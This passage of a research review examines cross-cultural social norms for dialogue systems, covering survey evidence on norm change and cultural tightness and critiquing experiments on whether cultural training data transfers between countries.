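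Most of the 14 behaviours got somewhat lower ratings in 2023, and fighting and arguing fell the most. Participants also rated how loud, aggressive, space-consuming and pleasurable each behaviour was. An index of these four ratings explained 64% of the variation in how much the behaviours' ratings changed. The effect came from how much a behaviour disturbed bystanders, and how pleasurable it was made no detectable difference.

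Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova suggest that people change their minds when they hear an argument that a behaviour harms others or is unfair to them. Such arguments apply to shouting on a bus but not to reading there, so norms against shouting should gradually strengthen. The evidence fits this account, but it covers only 14 behaviours.

The 1974 raters were all students, while the 2023 raters were more varied. The researchers think this difference probably doesn't explain their findings, because the average ratings of men and women, older and younger people, and liberals and conservatives correlated at 0.97 or above across behaviours. This is a good reason to trust the finding that ratings for arguing fell more than those for other behaviours, but a weaker reason to trust the general decline. Correlations ignore differences in level, so they would be just as high if students rated everything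 half a point more leniently than other people.

The American ratings mostly fell over fifty years, while the international ones rose very slightly over twenty. The studies covered different behaviours, periods and places, so these results don't conflict. The 1974 list includes behaviours that bother other people, such as fighting, shouting and belching, while the international comparison includes some that mostly don't, such as using headphones and reading newspapers. Both studies found that arguing has become less acceptable. Stockholm University's *The road to civilization goes through threat and punishment* describes earlier research which found that norms about hygiene and violence have grown stricter in many societies over a still longer period.

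### Tight and loose cultures

Two societies can have the same norm but react differently when someone breaks it. Gelfand, Raver and colleagues call a culture tight if it has many strong norms and tolerates little deviance, and loose if it has weak norms and tolerates deviance. They measured this by asking 6,823 people in 33 nations how much they agreed with six statements, such as that people in their country almost always comply with social norms.

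Tightness scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, averaging 6.5. South Korea scored 10.0, China 7.9 and the United States 5.1. Current dialogue datasets therefore include fairly tight and fairly loose cultures, but none close to the loosest, such as Ukraine, Estonia (2.6) and Hungary (2.9). People in tighter nations also considered fewer behaviours appropriate in a given situation (a correlation of 0.55).

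Tightness matters for a dialogue system because it affects how serious a violation is. The label "violated" does not distinguish a breach that listeners would not mind much from one that would cause lasting offence. Even if a norm held in both China and Estonia, Estonians might find it excessive for an assistant like SADAS to interrupt them over a breach.

Gelfand, Raver and colleagues argue that societies become tight because threats such as disasters, disease and invasion force people to coordinate. After adjusting for national wealth, tightness correlates across nations with natural disasters (0.47) and with territorial threats from neighbours between 1918 and 2001 (0.41), though these correlations do not establish the direction of causation.

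*Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Andrighetto, Szekely and colleagues, 2024) compared surveys from 2019 with surveys from March to July 2020, using answers from 30,431 people in 43 countries. Tightness fell slightly, by 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had expected it to rise. Norms about behaviour in specific situations, such as wearing headphones at a funeral, showed no reliable change.

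Hand-washing norms were the exception. Out of six occasions, such as before a meal or after shaking someone's hand, participants chose an average of 4.07 before the pandemic and 4.50 during it. This is an increase of 0.32 standard deviations, and the average rose in 41 of 42 countries. *Acculturation of hygiene norms among immigrants to Sweden* reports that only two of the survey's 13 hygiene items, washing hands after coming home and after shaking hands, changed significantly. So norms can change within months, but in this case the only ones that did were those people thought would protect them.

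National tightness seems quite stable. Andrighetto and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between countries' scores from 2000–2003 and those from 2019. A developer could therefore use tightness scores from several years ago and be reasonably confident that the order of countries has not changed much.

It's less clear what such scores predict. If people in tight cultures pay more attention to norms, then telling them what others do should influence them more. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (Acierno, Tedaldi et al., 2026) tested this idea with data from 16,089 people in 42 countries. Participants saw either one of three messages about other people's concern or action on climate change, or an unrelated passage from *Great Expectations*. The messages were not uniformly more effective in tighter countries. Climate change is very different from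 everyday etiquette, so the finding may not extend to apologies or requests.

A single tightness score also hides differences between kinds of behaviour. Eriksson and colleagues found that more individualistic societies are more permissive in general, but less so about inconsiderate behaviour. Multiplying the severity of every violation in a dataset by a country's tightness score would therefore give some violations the wrong severity.

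### What Americans and Chinese expect of different roles

The survey evidence closest to dialogue concerns what people in particular relationships should do and say. Buchtel, Ma and Guan surveyed 401 Americans and 392 Chinese people for *Assessing the Similarity of Injunctive Norm Profiles across Different Social Roles* (*Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*). Each participant read about two people having lunch at the same table in a casual restaurant, such as a grandfather and his grandson or a professor and a student. The 16 pairs varied in how close the two people were and whether they had equal status.

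Participants listed, in their own words, two to four things that each person should do, so the researchers did not have to decide in advance which behaviours mattered. Coders sorted 2,219 American and 1,466 Chinese answers into 71 categories. Buchtel and colleagues then compared how often each category came up for different roles. The table gives some of the behaviours mentioned more for one role than for others.

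| Role | Chinese answers | American answers |
|---|---|---|
| Older relative | Ask about work, school or romance; put food on the other's plate | Ask about work or school; give advice; express pride |
| Younger relative | Ask about health; put food on the other's plate | Offer to pay; be respectful; take advice |
| Close friends | Talk about work, school and life; reminisce | Talk about family and friends; laugh and joke |
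| Strangers and distant acquaintances | Interact very little | Make small talk without getting too personal |

Closeness mattered a great deal in both countries, and more in China. The lists for close and distant roles correlated at 0.30 in the American data and −0.17 in the Chinese data, a statistically significant difference. The lists for roles of different status were more alike, with an average correlation of 0.62 in the American data and 0.37 in the Chinese data, but this difference between the countries could be due to chance.

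A translation problem makes the result for status harder to interpret. The researchers asked Americans about equality "in status", but the Chinese word for status sounded unnatural, so they asked Chinese participants how equal the relationship was. On a seven-point scale, Americans rated the equal pairs 2.38 points more equal than the unequal pairs, while the gap for Chinese participants was only 0.96. The Chinese participants may have been answering a slightly different question, or they may have seen less inequality in these pairs, which would make any effect of status harder to detect.

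These results support recording closeness and status in a norm dataset, as SocialDial does. They also count against Hua and colleagues' assumption that norms tied to such factors are language-agnostic, because the same relationship calls for different behaviour in the two countries. For example, in the Chinese answers, family members show care by reminding each other to dress warmly. An annotator could label such a reminder as keeping a norm in a Chinese dialogue, but the American answers give no basis for the same label. They give no basis for labelling it a violation either, because respondents can leave out a behaviour without objecting to it.

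In the Chinese answers, between 21% and 25% of the suggestions for distant roles were to interact very little. This suggests a gap in the datasets, because a collection of seven-turn conversations can hardly represent a norm of avoiding conversation.

### Variation within countries and limits of the samples

In the 33-nation survey, nationality accounted for 31% of the differences between individuals in how much they thought everyday situations restrict behaviour, and 13% of the differences in perceived tightness. The remainder comes from differences between people in the same country and from noise in their answers. A national average can still be reliable despite this variation, but it predicts any particular user's views less well.

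Region is one source of such variation. *Where You Are Is Who You Are?* describes an index of tightness for the 50 American states that puts Mississippi, Alabama and Arkansas among the tightest and California, Oregon and Washington among the loosest. The American participants in the 33-nation survey came from Washington, DC, Maryland and Virginia, so the United States' score of 5.1 might have been different with participants from Alabama or Oregon.

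The samples from other countries were also narrow. The Chinese score came from 235 people in Beijing, and the South Korean score from 196 people in Seoul, 73.5% of whom were students. In the 90-society survey, the average age was 27 and at least 55% of participants were students. Age matters for conversational norms such as those about compliments, on which older and younger speakers in mainland China differ.

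Eriksson and colleagues checked their samples against representative surveys of the same societies. The correlations were 0.72 for attitudes to matters such as divorce and abortion, and 0.81 for religious belief. The samples therefore seem good enough to rank societies roughly, which is easier than estimating what share of a population holds a norm.

Some participants may also have answered carelessly. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 passed the attention check, and the pass rate differed widely between societies. Excluding those who failed did not change the main conclusions, but it reversed a smaller result about behaviours that are inconsiderate only in certain situations, such as laughing out loud in a library. It is therefore unclear whether these behaviours have become more or less acceptable.

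### How long a norm dataset might stay usable

No survey has measured how long a norm dataset stays usable, so the estimate here is an inference from the rates of change above. It assumes that a label becomes wrong when a behaviour's average rating crosses the middle of the scale. If the norms in a dataset are spread evenly along the scale, then

share of labels that become wrong ≈ typical change in rating / length of the scale

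Over about twenty years, the average behaviour's rating in the international comparison changed by 0.21 points on a 5-point scale. Dividing by 5 gives an estimated change in about 4% of labels. Changes within a single country were larger because countries differed from the international average. Allowing for those differences, the typical change was about 0.41 points, or 8% of labels, although part of this is sampling error. In a dataset of norms about everyday public behaviour, perhaps fewer than one label in ten would therefore become outdated over two decades.

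A dataset's country of origin can matter more than its age. By the same calculation, the estimated gap of 0.9 points between Ethiopia and Sweden would change about 18% of labels. So for everyday public behaviour, a twenty-year-old dataset from the target country would probably mislead a developer less than a new one from a very different country.

These figures are probably too optimistic for norm-annotated dialogue. A dataset that focuses on norms that cultures disagree about may have many ratings near the middle of the scale, where a small change can reverse a label. Some conversational norms also change much faster than norms about eating or singing in public. In the two studies of compliments in Xi'an, the share of replies that rejected the compliment (not counting explanations) fell by about four percentage points a year, based on publication dates. At that rate, a reply that 60% of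 people consider right would be a minority choice within three years.

Xi'an may be an extreme case, since both studies relied on students and written questionnaires, and China was changing unusually fast. But it suggests that the norms in a dataset shouldn't all be rechecked on the same schedule. It would be reasonable to recheck norms about compliments, modesty, flirting and disagreement with people from the culture every three to five years, and to leave norms about quiet in libraries or conduct at funerals for a decade or more, though these intervals go beyond the data. Whether a language model trained on newer text would pick up such changes by itself is a separate question.

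Datasets would need separate checks after sudden events. A dataset finished in late 2019 could have labelled a refusal to shake hands as a breach of a greeting norm. Andrighetto and colleagues did not ask about handshakes, but the rapid change in hand-washing norms suggests that this label could have been wrong within months, though most of the others would still have been right.

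## Training experiments: whether data from one culture helps in another

Several teams have tested whether training a model on data from one culture improves it in another, and scores often do rise. In the most detailed experiment, though, nearly all of the gain also appeared when the examples came from the other side of the world, so shared norms probably contributed little to it.

Most of these experiments test models on multiple-choice questions or short statements about etiquette. Only one has models continue conversations, and each model in it works in a single language.

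### Twelve examples from one Arab country

*Cross-Cultural Transfer of Commonsense Reasoning in LLMs* (Almheiri, Hossam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether examples from one Arab country improve a model's answers about others. It uses ArabCulture, a set of about 3,200 hand-written statements from 13 countries, each with one correct ending and two wrong ones. The statements cover 12 topics, including food, weddings, family relationships and idioms. One statement from Algeria describes a mother who likes to make a dessert as a good omen on happy occasions. The possible endings are date cookies, drinks and khfaf (a fried dough), which is presumably the correct one.

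For each country, the researchers set aside about a tenth of the statements for training and the rest for testing. They took 12 training examples from one country, one per topic, gave them to a model and tested it on all 13 countries. They repeated this with each of the other countries as the source.

The researchers put the examples in the prompt for some models and trained others on them with DITTO, a preference-training method. DITTO repeatedly samples the model's own answers and trains the model to prefer the human-written examples to those answers.

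The experiments also used two tests. In the multiple-choice test, the model sees the three options and picks one. In the completion test, the model is correct if it assigns the highest probability to the right ending. Random guessing would score about 33% on either test.

Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B are multilingual, while ALLaM-7B and SILMA-9B focus on Arabic. The table gives each model's multiple-choice accuracy, averaged over the 13 source countries.

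| Model | No examples | In-context examples | DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.65% | 69.30% | 69.21% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 34.56% | 38.16% | 57.31% |
| ALLaM-7B | 69.90% | 55.02% | 70.04% |
| SILMA-9B | 70.81% | 71.27% | 71.90% |

The multilingual models improved a lot, at least with DITTO, while the Arabic-focused ones improved little or got worse. Almheiri and colleagues conclude that the models develop a broader understanding of Arab culture rather than just memorising facts about one country.

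### How much of the gain needs Arab content

A comparison in the same paper makes this conclusion doubtful. The researchers also gave Qwen and ALLaM 12 examples from the United States, 12 from Aceh and 12 from Papua, which is at the opposite end of Indonesia from Aceh, and again tested them on the Arab questions. These are the results with in-context examples.

| Source of the 12 examples | Qwen, multiple choice | Qwen, completion | ALLaM, multiple choice | ALLaM, completion |
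|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.65% | 32.89% | 69.90% | 36.35% |
| Arab countries (average) | 69.30% | 35.77% | 55.02% | 39.88% |
| United States | 68.71% | 35.03% | 65.63% | 38.71% |
| Aceh | 69.09% | 34.15% | 65.63% | 38.14% |
| Papua | 71.13% | 34.49% | 71.22% | 37.76% |

Subtracting one transfer gain from another gives a rough estimate of what the Arab content contributed:

contribution of Arab content = gain from Arab examples − gain from non-Arab examples

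On multiple choice, Qwen gained 17.65 points from Arab examples and 17.06 from American ones. The American examples therefore produced about 97% of the gain, and the Arab content added about 0.6 points. Arab examples gained 0.2 points more than examples from Aceh and 1.8 points less than examples from Papua. Each score is based on roughly 2,900 questions and has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so none of these differences is clearly distinguishable from zero.

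The results for the two Indonesian provinces also fit poorly with an explanation based on shared culture. Aceh is overwhelmingly Muslim and Papua is mostly Christian, so on that explanation Acehnese examples should have helped more than Papuan ones with questions about Arab customs. They helped slightly less in context, and the two provinces tied under DITTO (67.17% each, compared with 69.94% for the American examples).

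A country's own examples had no real advantage on this test. On average across countries, in-context examples raised Qwen's accuracy by 17.9 points in the country they came from and by 17.7 points in the other 12. Sudan and Yemen each gained less from their own examples than from those of any other Arab country.

Almheiri and colleagues interpret the comparison as evidence that cultural commonsense transfers beyond the Arab world, and say that similarity between cultures helps but isn't necessary. They judged that seven of the 12 American examples either did not conflict with Arab values or were specific to the United States. They think this may explain why those examples worked, but knowing about American customs can't help a model choose khfaf over date cookies.

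The alternative explanation is that the models already knew many of the answers, and the examples mainly taught them how to respond to a three-option question. Several other results fit this format effect better than they fit cultural learning.

- Gemma started at 34.56%, barely above chance, although it is about as large as SILMA, which started at 70.81%. After DITTO training on 12 Egyptian examples about food, it reached 72%. It is hard to see how 12 statements about Egyptian food could teach a model that much about 13 countries.
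- Qwen with examples, and ALLaM and SILMA without any, all score about 70%. This would make sense if models of this size know roughly 70% of the answers and only some of them need help in giving those answers.
- Using only food examples worked better for Gemma than covering all 12 topics did. The average gain under DITTO was 27.7 points with food examples and 22.8 with mixed ones, even though the test covered every topic.
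- Increasing the number of examples from 12 to 100 raised Qwen's average gain under DITTO only from 17.6 to 19.3 points. A model can learn an answer format from a few examples, but learning the customs of 13 countries should take many more.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to identify a statement's country from Qwen's internal activations, before and after DITTO training on Emirati examples. Of the four countries they compared, only the UAE became easier to identify, yet Qwen's accuracy rose for all 13 countries. They see this as a sign that targeted training also helps other cultures indirectly. The result is equally consistent with the improvement elsewhere having nothing to do with how the model represents those cultures.

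Learning the answer format doesn't explain all the gains. If that were all Gemma needed, 12 worked examples in the prompt should have been enough, but they raised its score by only 3.6 points. The gains also varied by topic. Qwen gained 15.5 points in context on family relationships and 4.8 on idioms. A format effect could still explain this difference if Qwen already knew more about family life than about idioms, but the experiment can't confirm that. A control with 12 non-cultural three-option questions would have helped a great deal, but the paper doesn't include one.

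ALLaM's results are the strangest because in-context examples from each of the 13 Arab countries left it with a lower multiple-choice score than examples from any of the three non-Arab sources. Arab examples lowered its score by 14.9 points on average, and Egyptian ones by 25.3. American and Acehnese examples lowered it by only 4.3 points, and Papuan ones raised it by 1.3. The paper gives no specific cause, but the results mean developers can't assume that examples from a nearby culture will do no harm.

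The results also don't support picking a "best" source country. Almheiri and colleagues rank Syria, Jordan and the UAE highest, with average gains of about 5 points across all models and methods. But Lebanese examples raised Gemma's score under DITTO by 7.2 points when they covered 12 topics and by 32.0 when they were all about food. Since the choice of 12 examples matters this much, a ranking based on one set per country mostly reflects which examples were chosen.

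These models are also small and, as of late 2026, old. A current model that already follows the answer format would have much less to gain, so a dozen examples probably wouldn't improve its score by 17 points.

### A small local effect in the completion test

The completion test doesn't give models a list of options, so learning to choose from one can't help much. Gains on this test are small, and the Arab examples still help the most. Qwen scored 35.77% with Arab examples in context, compared with 34.15% to 35.03% with examples from the other three sources. ALLaM's scores follow the same pattern but are slightly higher.

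The country-by-country results are more informative. These are Qwen's average in-context gains on completion, from the largest to the smallest.

| Source of the examples | Gain on completion |
|---|---|
| The country being tested | 4.8 points |
| Another Arab country | 2.7 points |
| United States | 2.1 points |
| Papua | 1.6 points |
| Aceh | 1.3 points |

A country's own examples helped most, followed by those from other Arab countries. Egypt, Jordan, the UAE and Yemen each gained more from their own examples than from any other Arab country's. So some local knowledge, or at least local vocabulary and writing style, probably carries over within a country and, more weakly, within the region.

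The effect is tiny in absolute terms, however. Qwen began at chance level (32.89%), and even with a country's own examples it would score only about 38%. The differences between the last four rows are small enough to be noise, which may be why Aceh comes last although it shares a majority religion with the Arab countries. The pattern also depends on the method. Under DITTO, American examples gave both models higher completion scores than examples from Arab countries did on average (34.46% against 33.16% for Qwen, and 38.91% against 35.06% for ALLaM).

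If culture drove the gains, they should also be larger between similar countries. Almheiri and colleagues tested this by correlating the size of the gain with the distance between capitals and with cultural similarity. The average correlation for each combination of model, method and test was between −0.25 and 0.13 for distance and between −0.27 and 0.33 for similarity, on a scale from −1 to 1. On multiple choice, the similarity correlations were positive for the two multilingual models and negative for the two Arabic-focused ones.

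Even the highest of these correlations, 0.33, would mean that similarity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in gains. The similarity measure is also crude. It compares the average embedding of each country's statements (an embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from text), and two statements about wedding food can have similar embeddings but describe incompatible customs. The weak correlations are therefore only mild evidence against cultural transfer, but they give a developer no basis for choosing a source country by its location or similarity score.

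### Fine-tuning on norms from several cultures

Twelve examples might be too few to teach a model about a culture. In *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*, Pham, Qu and colleagues (2024) used about 156,000 norm statements, which they had ChatGPT write for six cultures: American, British, Canadian, Chinese, Indian and Afghan. Each statement was based on a combination of social factors, such as the speakers' relationship and the formality of the occasion. Many of these factors came from SocialDial.

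The researchers then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge whether a behaviour is acceptable. They tested it on EtiCor, a set of statements about etiquette in five regions. The training norms concern interactions between people, but EtiCor contains single statements, not dialogue.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on NormBank, an older collection of norms written by people. They also tried retrieval, which adds the most relevant norm from the new collection to the prompt without changing the model's weights. The table gives F1 scores.

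| Region in EtiCor | Cultures from the region in the training data | Llama 3 | Fine-tuned on Multi-Cultural Norm Base | Fine-tuned on NormBank | With one retrieved norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America and Europe | American, British, Canadian | 82.62 | 92.27 | 84.07 | 84.95 |
| India | Indian | 70.98 | 80.72 | 69.62 | 73.30 |
| Middle East and Africa | None (Afghan is the closest) | 71.03 | 78.94 | 69.11 | 73.69 |
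| East Asia (without China) | None (Chinese is the closest) | 69.97 | 76.99 | 66.88 | 73.75 |
| Latin America | None | 67.66 | 76.05 | 63.87 | 72.38 |

*(The second column describes Multi-Cultural Norm Base only.)*

The Latin American result is the most useful because none of the six training cultures is Latin American. The score there rose by 8.4 points, nearly as much as the 9.7 points in India and in North America and Europe. East Asia gained 7.0 points, although EtiCor's East Asian part leaves out China, the only East Asian culture in the training data. On average, these two regions, where the training and test cultures don't overlap, gained about four-fifths as much as the regions where they do.

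Transfer looks weaker when the gain is measured as a share of the possible improvement. Training closed 56% of the gap to a perfect score in North America and Europe and 34% in India, but only 26% in Latin America and 23% in East Asia. By either measure, the gain depends partly on the training data's coverage of a region and partly on something else.

Here too, part of what the model learned is probably the task format, since the base model had no practice at this judgement. The researchers' norms all described recommended behaviour, so they created examples of bad behaviour by automatically negating some of the statements. The trained model could therefore have learned to spot negated wording, which would raise its score in every region if EtiCor's unacceptable statements have similar wording.

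The retrieval results suggest that some content transfers too. A retrieved norm is a plain statement, not a worked answer, so it shows little about format. Retrieving one still raised the Latin American score by 4.7 points, the largest retrieval gain of any region. Many rules of etiquette are probably similar enough across cultures that an Indian or British version helps with a Latin American question. Eriksson and colleagues similarly found that people in different societies largely agree on which everyday behaviours are appropriate in which settings.

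Training on NormBank had the opposite effect. The score rose only in North America, stayed the same in Europe and fell in every other region, with the largest drop, 3.8 points, in Latin America. Pham and colleagues point out that almost 30% of NormBank is North American, which could explain the improvement there. This is the clearest case here of norm data from some cultures making a model worse in others. But part of the loss could come from a mismatch in format, since NormBank uses three labels (expected, okay and unexpected) and describes situations as lists of conditions, while EtiCor requires a yes-or-no judgement about a sentence.

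Pham and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction. Fine-tuning on their own data raised Llama 3's F1 on NormBank's three-way questions from 9.7 to 30.8, which they take as evidence that their data generalises well. But the starting score matters. An F1 of 9.7 is far below what random guessing among three labels would normally give, so the model was probably answering in the wrong way before fine-tuning. The final score of 30.8 is close to guessing.

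*CultureBank* (2024) reports smaller gains on tasks where format matters less. The researchers extracted descriptions of cultural behaviour from TikTok comments, for example that people in Japan don't tip. They trained models on 9,402 of these descriptions and then on about 2,000 questions and answers. To test a model, they asked it for practical advice, such as how to thank someone in Japan, and had GPT-4 judge whether the answer reflected the relevant description.

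Most of the test descriptions came from outside the domains in the training data. Llama-2-7B's score rose from 62.5 to 64.7, and the score of Mixtral, a larger model, rose from 66.9 to 68.7 with preference training. These gains of about 2 points are closer to the gain from Arab examples on completion than to the 17-point gain from those examples on multiple choice.

The researchers also tried the trained models on two unrelated tests. GlobalOpinionQA compares a model's answers with survey response distributions in different countries. In CultureNLI, a model predicts whether American or Indian annotators judged that one sentence follows from another.

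| Mixtral version | CultureBank's own test | GlobalOpinionQA (similarity) | CultureNLI, American | CultureNLI, Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.9 | 79.5 | 59.9 | 60.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.5 | 81.8 | 61.5 | 61.3 |
| Preference training | 68.7 | 80.5 | 56.3 | 55.4 |

In *CultureBank*, models given ordinary fine-tuning beat the untrained ones on both outside tests, but the preference-trained version lost 3.6 and 5.4 points on CultureNLI. The paper nevertheless says that the trained models did better on both tests. The preference-trained version also scored highest on CultureBank's own test, so a developer who used only that test would have picked the version that transferred worst. The paper warns that training on cultural facts or question-answering may not be enough for a conversational assistant, which would also need data from multi-turn conversations.

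### Moral dilemmas in six languages

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, made a fuller comparison by training a separate version of a model on each of six languages (English, Spanish, Chinese, Korean, Hindi and Malay) and testing each version on all six. They concluded that linguistic similarity helps transfer but cultural similarity doesn't.

The MCLASH test contains 1,852 long descriptions of moral dilemmas, each with five character descriptions. The model must classify an action as acceptable to the character, unacceptable or ambiguous. In one dilemma, a fire chief in Oregon believes that he and his off-duty firefighters can keep the wood from trees they have cut down, and an ethics commission reprimands him. In one description, the character cares deeply about ethical conduct in public service but also about forgiving honest mistakes, so the correct answer to whether the character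 would find punishing the chief acceptable is "ambiguous".

A model produced the other five versions by adapting the English dilemmas to each culture, and native speakers revised the results. The Korean version might replace Amazon with Naver, a large Korean technology company. The model was instructed to preserve the human values at stake in each dilemma.

For training, the researchers used synthetic dilemmas of the same kind, 500 per language. They had the model Qwen3-4B write out its reasoning and an answer, then trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

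Training on Korean data raised F1 on Hindi by 2.1 points, and training on Hindi raised F1 on Korean by the same amount. Both languages put the verb at the end of a sentence. Transfer also improved results among English, Spanish and Malay, which share the Latin alphabet and a basic word order. Training on Chinese raised F1 on Korean by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean lowered F1 on Chinese by 0.4, although Lee and colleagues regard the two cultures as similar because of their shared Confucian tradition.

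The evidence for this conclusion is weak. It comes mainly from one pair of similar cultures. The Korean test has about 1,600 items, so its score has a standard error of at least 1.2 points, and the difference between 0.8 and 2.1 could easily be due to chance. Korean and Hindi were also the two languages in which the untrained model did worst, so they had the most room to improve from any training.

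A more basic problem is that the correct answers follow from the character's stated values. A reader who knew nothing about Korea could answer the Korean questions correctly, given a good translation. The six versions differ in language and setting, but much less in which answers are correct, so cultural similarity was unlikely to affect the results. MCLASH tests whether a model can reason from given values in a given language, not whether a Chinese norm about apologies would mislead a model in Korea.

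Other results in the paper fit this interpretation. Training on Korean raised the Korean score by 9.8 points, which the researchers attribute to the language's unusual script and honorifics. But they also required the model to reason in the language of the question, and this alone had lowered the untrained model's Korean score from 56.7 to 51.2. Training on all six languages raised it to 57.9. Most of that 6.7-point gain therefore recovered the points lost by reasoning in Korean, which depends on language skill rather than knowledge of norms.

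For both English and Chinese, training on data in the same language lowered the model's score, while training on data in a different language raised it. This goes against the usual advice to collect data in the target language. Lee and colleagues suggest that training on one language can reinforce its cultural biases and that training on several reduces them. They didn't test this explanation, and a small model that already reasons fairly well in English might get slightly worse after any narrow training.

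### NormGenesis and "generalisation" in dialogue

NormGenesis is the only dataset in this group with norm-annotated dialogues. Hong and colleagues write that models trained on it "generalize better across languages and domains". They compared models trained on 1,200 NormGenesis dialogues with models trained on a similar number from NormDial. They tested each model only in the language it was trained on, so the results support only the claim about domains.

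GPT-4o compared the continuations in pairs. The researchers tested three open models as well as GPT-4o-mini. In English, the version trained on NormGenesis won 65% of comparisons when the model was Llama-3-8B, 51% when it was Qwen-2.5-14B and 56% when it was Qwen-2.5-32B. In Chinese, the NormGenesis versions of the two Qwen models won 71% and 79%, respectively. Native Chinese speakers who judged without knowing the source preferred the NormGenesis version 77% of the time, the NormDial version 18% and an untrained model 5%.

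Training on NormGenesis seems to produce better Chinese replies than training on NormDial, but the advantage in English is smaller and less certain. The reason for the improvement is less clear. GPT-4o made a single choice based on appropriateness, naturalness, coherence and fit with social norms, so a more fluent reply could win without being more polite. NormGenesis also came from a newer model than NormDial did, so better Chinese prose might explain much of the result.

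The Malay and Urdu pilot doesn't test transfer between cultures either, because nobody trained a dialogue model on its output. NormGenesis would suit a transfer experiment well because it has the same 12 norm categories and the same number of dialogues in all three languages. A team could train one model on the Korean dialogues and another on the Chinese ones, then have Chinese speakers judge both models' replies in Chinese.

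### Experiments that hold out whole countries

A stricter way to test transfer is to leave entire countries out of the training data and test only on those countries. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) does this for prompts. The researchers used DSPy, a tool that automatically searches for better prompts, to bring a model's answers to survey questions about values closer to those of each country's population. They divided the countries into five groups, optimised the prompt on four, and measured how far the model's answers still were from the population's in the fifth. They repeated this with each group held out in turn.

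The gains on the held-out countries were uneven, and not all were positive. Across the held-out countries and those used for optimisation, the model's answers moved least for some Western countries, whose populations were already close to its default answers. The shift was 0.14 for the United States and 4.29 for Jordan on the study's distance scale, so an average over all countries would be a poor guide to any one of them. The experiment concerns survey values and changes only the prompt, which makes it at best indirect evidence about dialogue, but a norm dataset needs a test of the same design.

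Transfer can also fail between tasks. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that training on general cultural data carries over poorly to detecting offensive language, where the cultural cues are subtle and depend on context. Similarly, a model trained on norm labels might learn to classify turns as violations without becoming more polite in its own replies.

The same paper finds that training one model on data from several cultures can make it worse, because the cultures interfere with one another. The researchers therefore give each culture its own adapter, a small set of extra weights, and send each question to the appropriate one. This seems to contradict the finding by Lee and colleagues that English and Chinese improved after training on other languages. The difference may be that the correct answers in Lee and colleagues' data never conflict between languages, since the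 character's values determine them. Norm datasets do contain conflicts, such as the one between NormDial's Chinese and American norms for answering praise. A developer who pools such data should at least label every dialogue with its culture, and should compare the pooled model with separate ones before relying on it.

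## Tests of finished models on the etiquette of many countries

General-purpose models are trained on text about most countries, so a developer may not need norm data from each one. Several teams have tested these models on etiquette around the world, including in dozens of countries that no dialogue dataset covers. In these tests, the models judge short stories, single statements or pictures rather than conversations. Tests with several turns or role-play raise other problems.

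These tests can find a model's weak spots, but they can't show that anything transferred from one culture to another. The researchers don't control what companies trained the models on, so a correct answer about Egypt could come from what the model learnt about other countries' norms or from a web page about Egypt.

### Knowing a norm and applying it

The most useful of these tests is NormAd (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025), a set of about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Its norms come from the Cultural Atlas, a website that Australian organisations set up to teach the Australian public about other cultures. Community experts, religious leaders and academics check the Atlas, which draws on interviews with members of each community.

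GPT-4 turned the norms into stories in English. For each story it also wrote a rule of thumb, which is the norm itself, and a value, which is a more abstract version of it. The stories name no country, and each ends with a question about whether someone's action was acceptable. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The correct answer for Egypt is no, because the norm there is to leave a little food as a sign of abundance.

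Each model judges the stories in three conditions.

- Given the rule of thumb, the model only has to compare the story with the rule. A wrong answer means that it failed to apply a norm that was in its prompt.
- Given only the country's name, the model has to know the norm as well as apply it.
- Given the country and the value, the model has a hint, though not always a good one. In the Egyptian story, the value is appreciation for the host's effort, which could just as easily suggest finishing the food.

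Subtracting one score from another then gives a rough estimate of how much the model doesn't know:

knowledge gap = accuracy with the rule − accuracy with only the country's name

GPT-3.5 made both kinds of mistake. In one story, Emily passes the salt with her left hand. GPT-3.5 labeled this acceptable when the prompt gave only the country and a value about attentive dining, but unacceptable when the prompt included the rule about passing things with the right hand. So it could apply the rule when given it, but otherwise either lacked the rule or failed to retrieve it. In another story, the rule is to give an odd number of flowers but never 13, and Anna brings 11 roses. GPT-3.5 labeled this unacceptable even with the rule in its prompt.

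In *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) ran a corrected version of the test on newer models. The table compares their findings with some of the original results.

| Who answered | Rule of thumb | Country and value | Country only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (original test) | 82% | 59% | 56% |
| GPT-4 (original test) | 88% | 62% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (2026) | 90% | 63% | 56% |
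| Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) | 93% | 72% | 65% |
| People | 96% | 92% | Not tested |

GPT-4 may have had an unfair advantage because it wrote the stories. The human scores also come from only a few people. Two Indian graduate students judged 480 stories when given the rule, and students from India, China and South Korea judged 12 stories each about their own country when given the value. Nobody measured how well people do when given only a country's name, and few people would do well on all 75 countries.

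The correct answers are based on the Cultural Atlas, not on a survey of the population. Given the rule, crowd workers in the United States, Mexico and India agreed with 87% of the labels in a sample of 300 stories. Most of these stories were about countries where they didn't live, so the workers could confirm that a label matched the rule but not that people in a country such as Kenya hold the norm.

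Like NormDial's lists, the test probably makes countries look more different than they are, because the instructions given to GPT-4 defined a rule of thumb as something appropriate in one culture but inappropriate in others.

### Why newer models seem to have barely improved

According to the table, country-only accuracy hardly rose between GPT-4 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and even Gemini 3.8 Flash gets a third of the stories wrong. Singh and colleagues found that much of this comes from how the test handles its third answer, "neither".

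A "neither" story is paired with an unrelated rule. In one, Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving, but the rule is about dressing neatly. When the prompt includes the rule, "neither" is clearly correct. In the country-only condition, the prompt gives just the word "Peru" instead of the rule. Peruvians presumably have views about guests who arrive early, so "yes" or "no" would be a sensible answer, but the scoring counts both as wrong.

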